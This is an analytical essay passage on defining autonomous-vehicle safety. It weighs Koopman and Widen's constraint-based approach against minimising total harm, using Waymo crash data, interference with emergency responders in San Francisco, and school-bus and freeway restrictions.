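Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, reject the idea that lower total harm makes a vehicle acceptably safe. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. For example, annual deaths might fall from 80 to 10 among people in cars but rise from 20 to 40 among pedestrians. They also describe a car that rolls through stop signs whenever the junction looks clear. They argue that even if a study showed that this reduced rear-end collisions, it would still be an automated breach of traffic law, and the company could face negligence claims if the car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

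Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. One can be causing less harm than human drivers, and others can cap the risk to a particular group or forbid a particular behaviour. A good score on one constraint does not make up for failing another. They concede that such constraints might reduce the benefits of automated driving, and possibly even its net safety.

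Someone who wants to minimise total harm can argue from that concession that if a constraint keeps safer cars off the road, human drivers will hit some people who would otherwise have been unharmed. Those people did not agree to bear that risk any more than the pedestrians did. The actual figures are also very different from the imagined ones. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or 7 instead of about 93, so a ban might well hurt pedestrians most. Teoh and colleagues cannot yet confirm this independently, because they found only one pedestrian crash serious enough to count, which gives a ratio of 0.24 (interval 0.03 to 1.69). For cyclists, three crashes gave a ratio of 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69), which is compatible with either a large reduction or a large increase.

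Emergency responders are a harder case for the total-harm view because crash statistics do not include delayed ambulances, so the crash rate could fall even as interference with responders increased. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents of robotaxi interference reported by San Francisco's fire department by August 2023. Nobody definitively showed that any of them had harmed a person, but 11 occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the busiest emergency services in the country.

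Restrictions rarely force a choice between following a rule and saving lives, which is the best answer to the charge that they cause deaths. Waymo did not need to pass school buses to protect pedestrians elsewhere. It could use safety drivers until it had corrected the fault, as Koopman suggested, and keep most of the benefit. A company that makes the public accept the faults to get the benefits has created the dilemma itself. Rules are also easier to check than risk estimates. A camera on a bus can record whether a car stopped, while estimating how many crashes a fleet prevented requires data the company holds.

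This is convincing for a rule against passing a school bus's stop arm or driving into a coned-off lane, but much less so for the broad bans that authorities use to enforce such rules. Barring the cars from every freeway is one way to keep them out of closed lanes. Similarly, the Austin and Atlanta school districts' requests that Waymo stay away during school runs are a way to keep its cars from passing stop arms. Because these measures are only means of enforcing a rule, they can fairly be judged by their side effects, including the trips they move to human drivers, and the break-even condition is suited to that.

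Judging whether the freeway ban prevents more injuries than it causes requires Waymo's injury rate on freeways, the human rate on the same roads, and an estimate of how displaced riders now travel. While Waymo keeps its driverless cars off freeways, it adds no driverless mileage there from which to measure its rate. In its supervised tests, if a specialist steers the car away from traffic cones, the test doesn't show what the car would have done alone.
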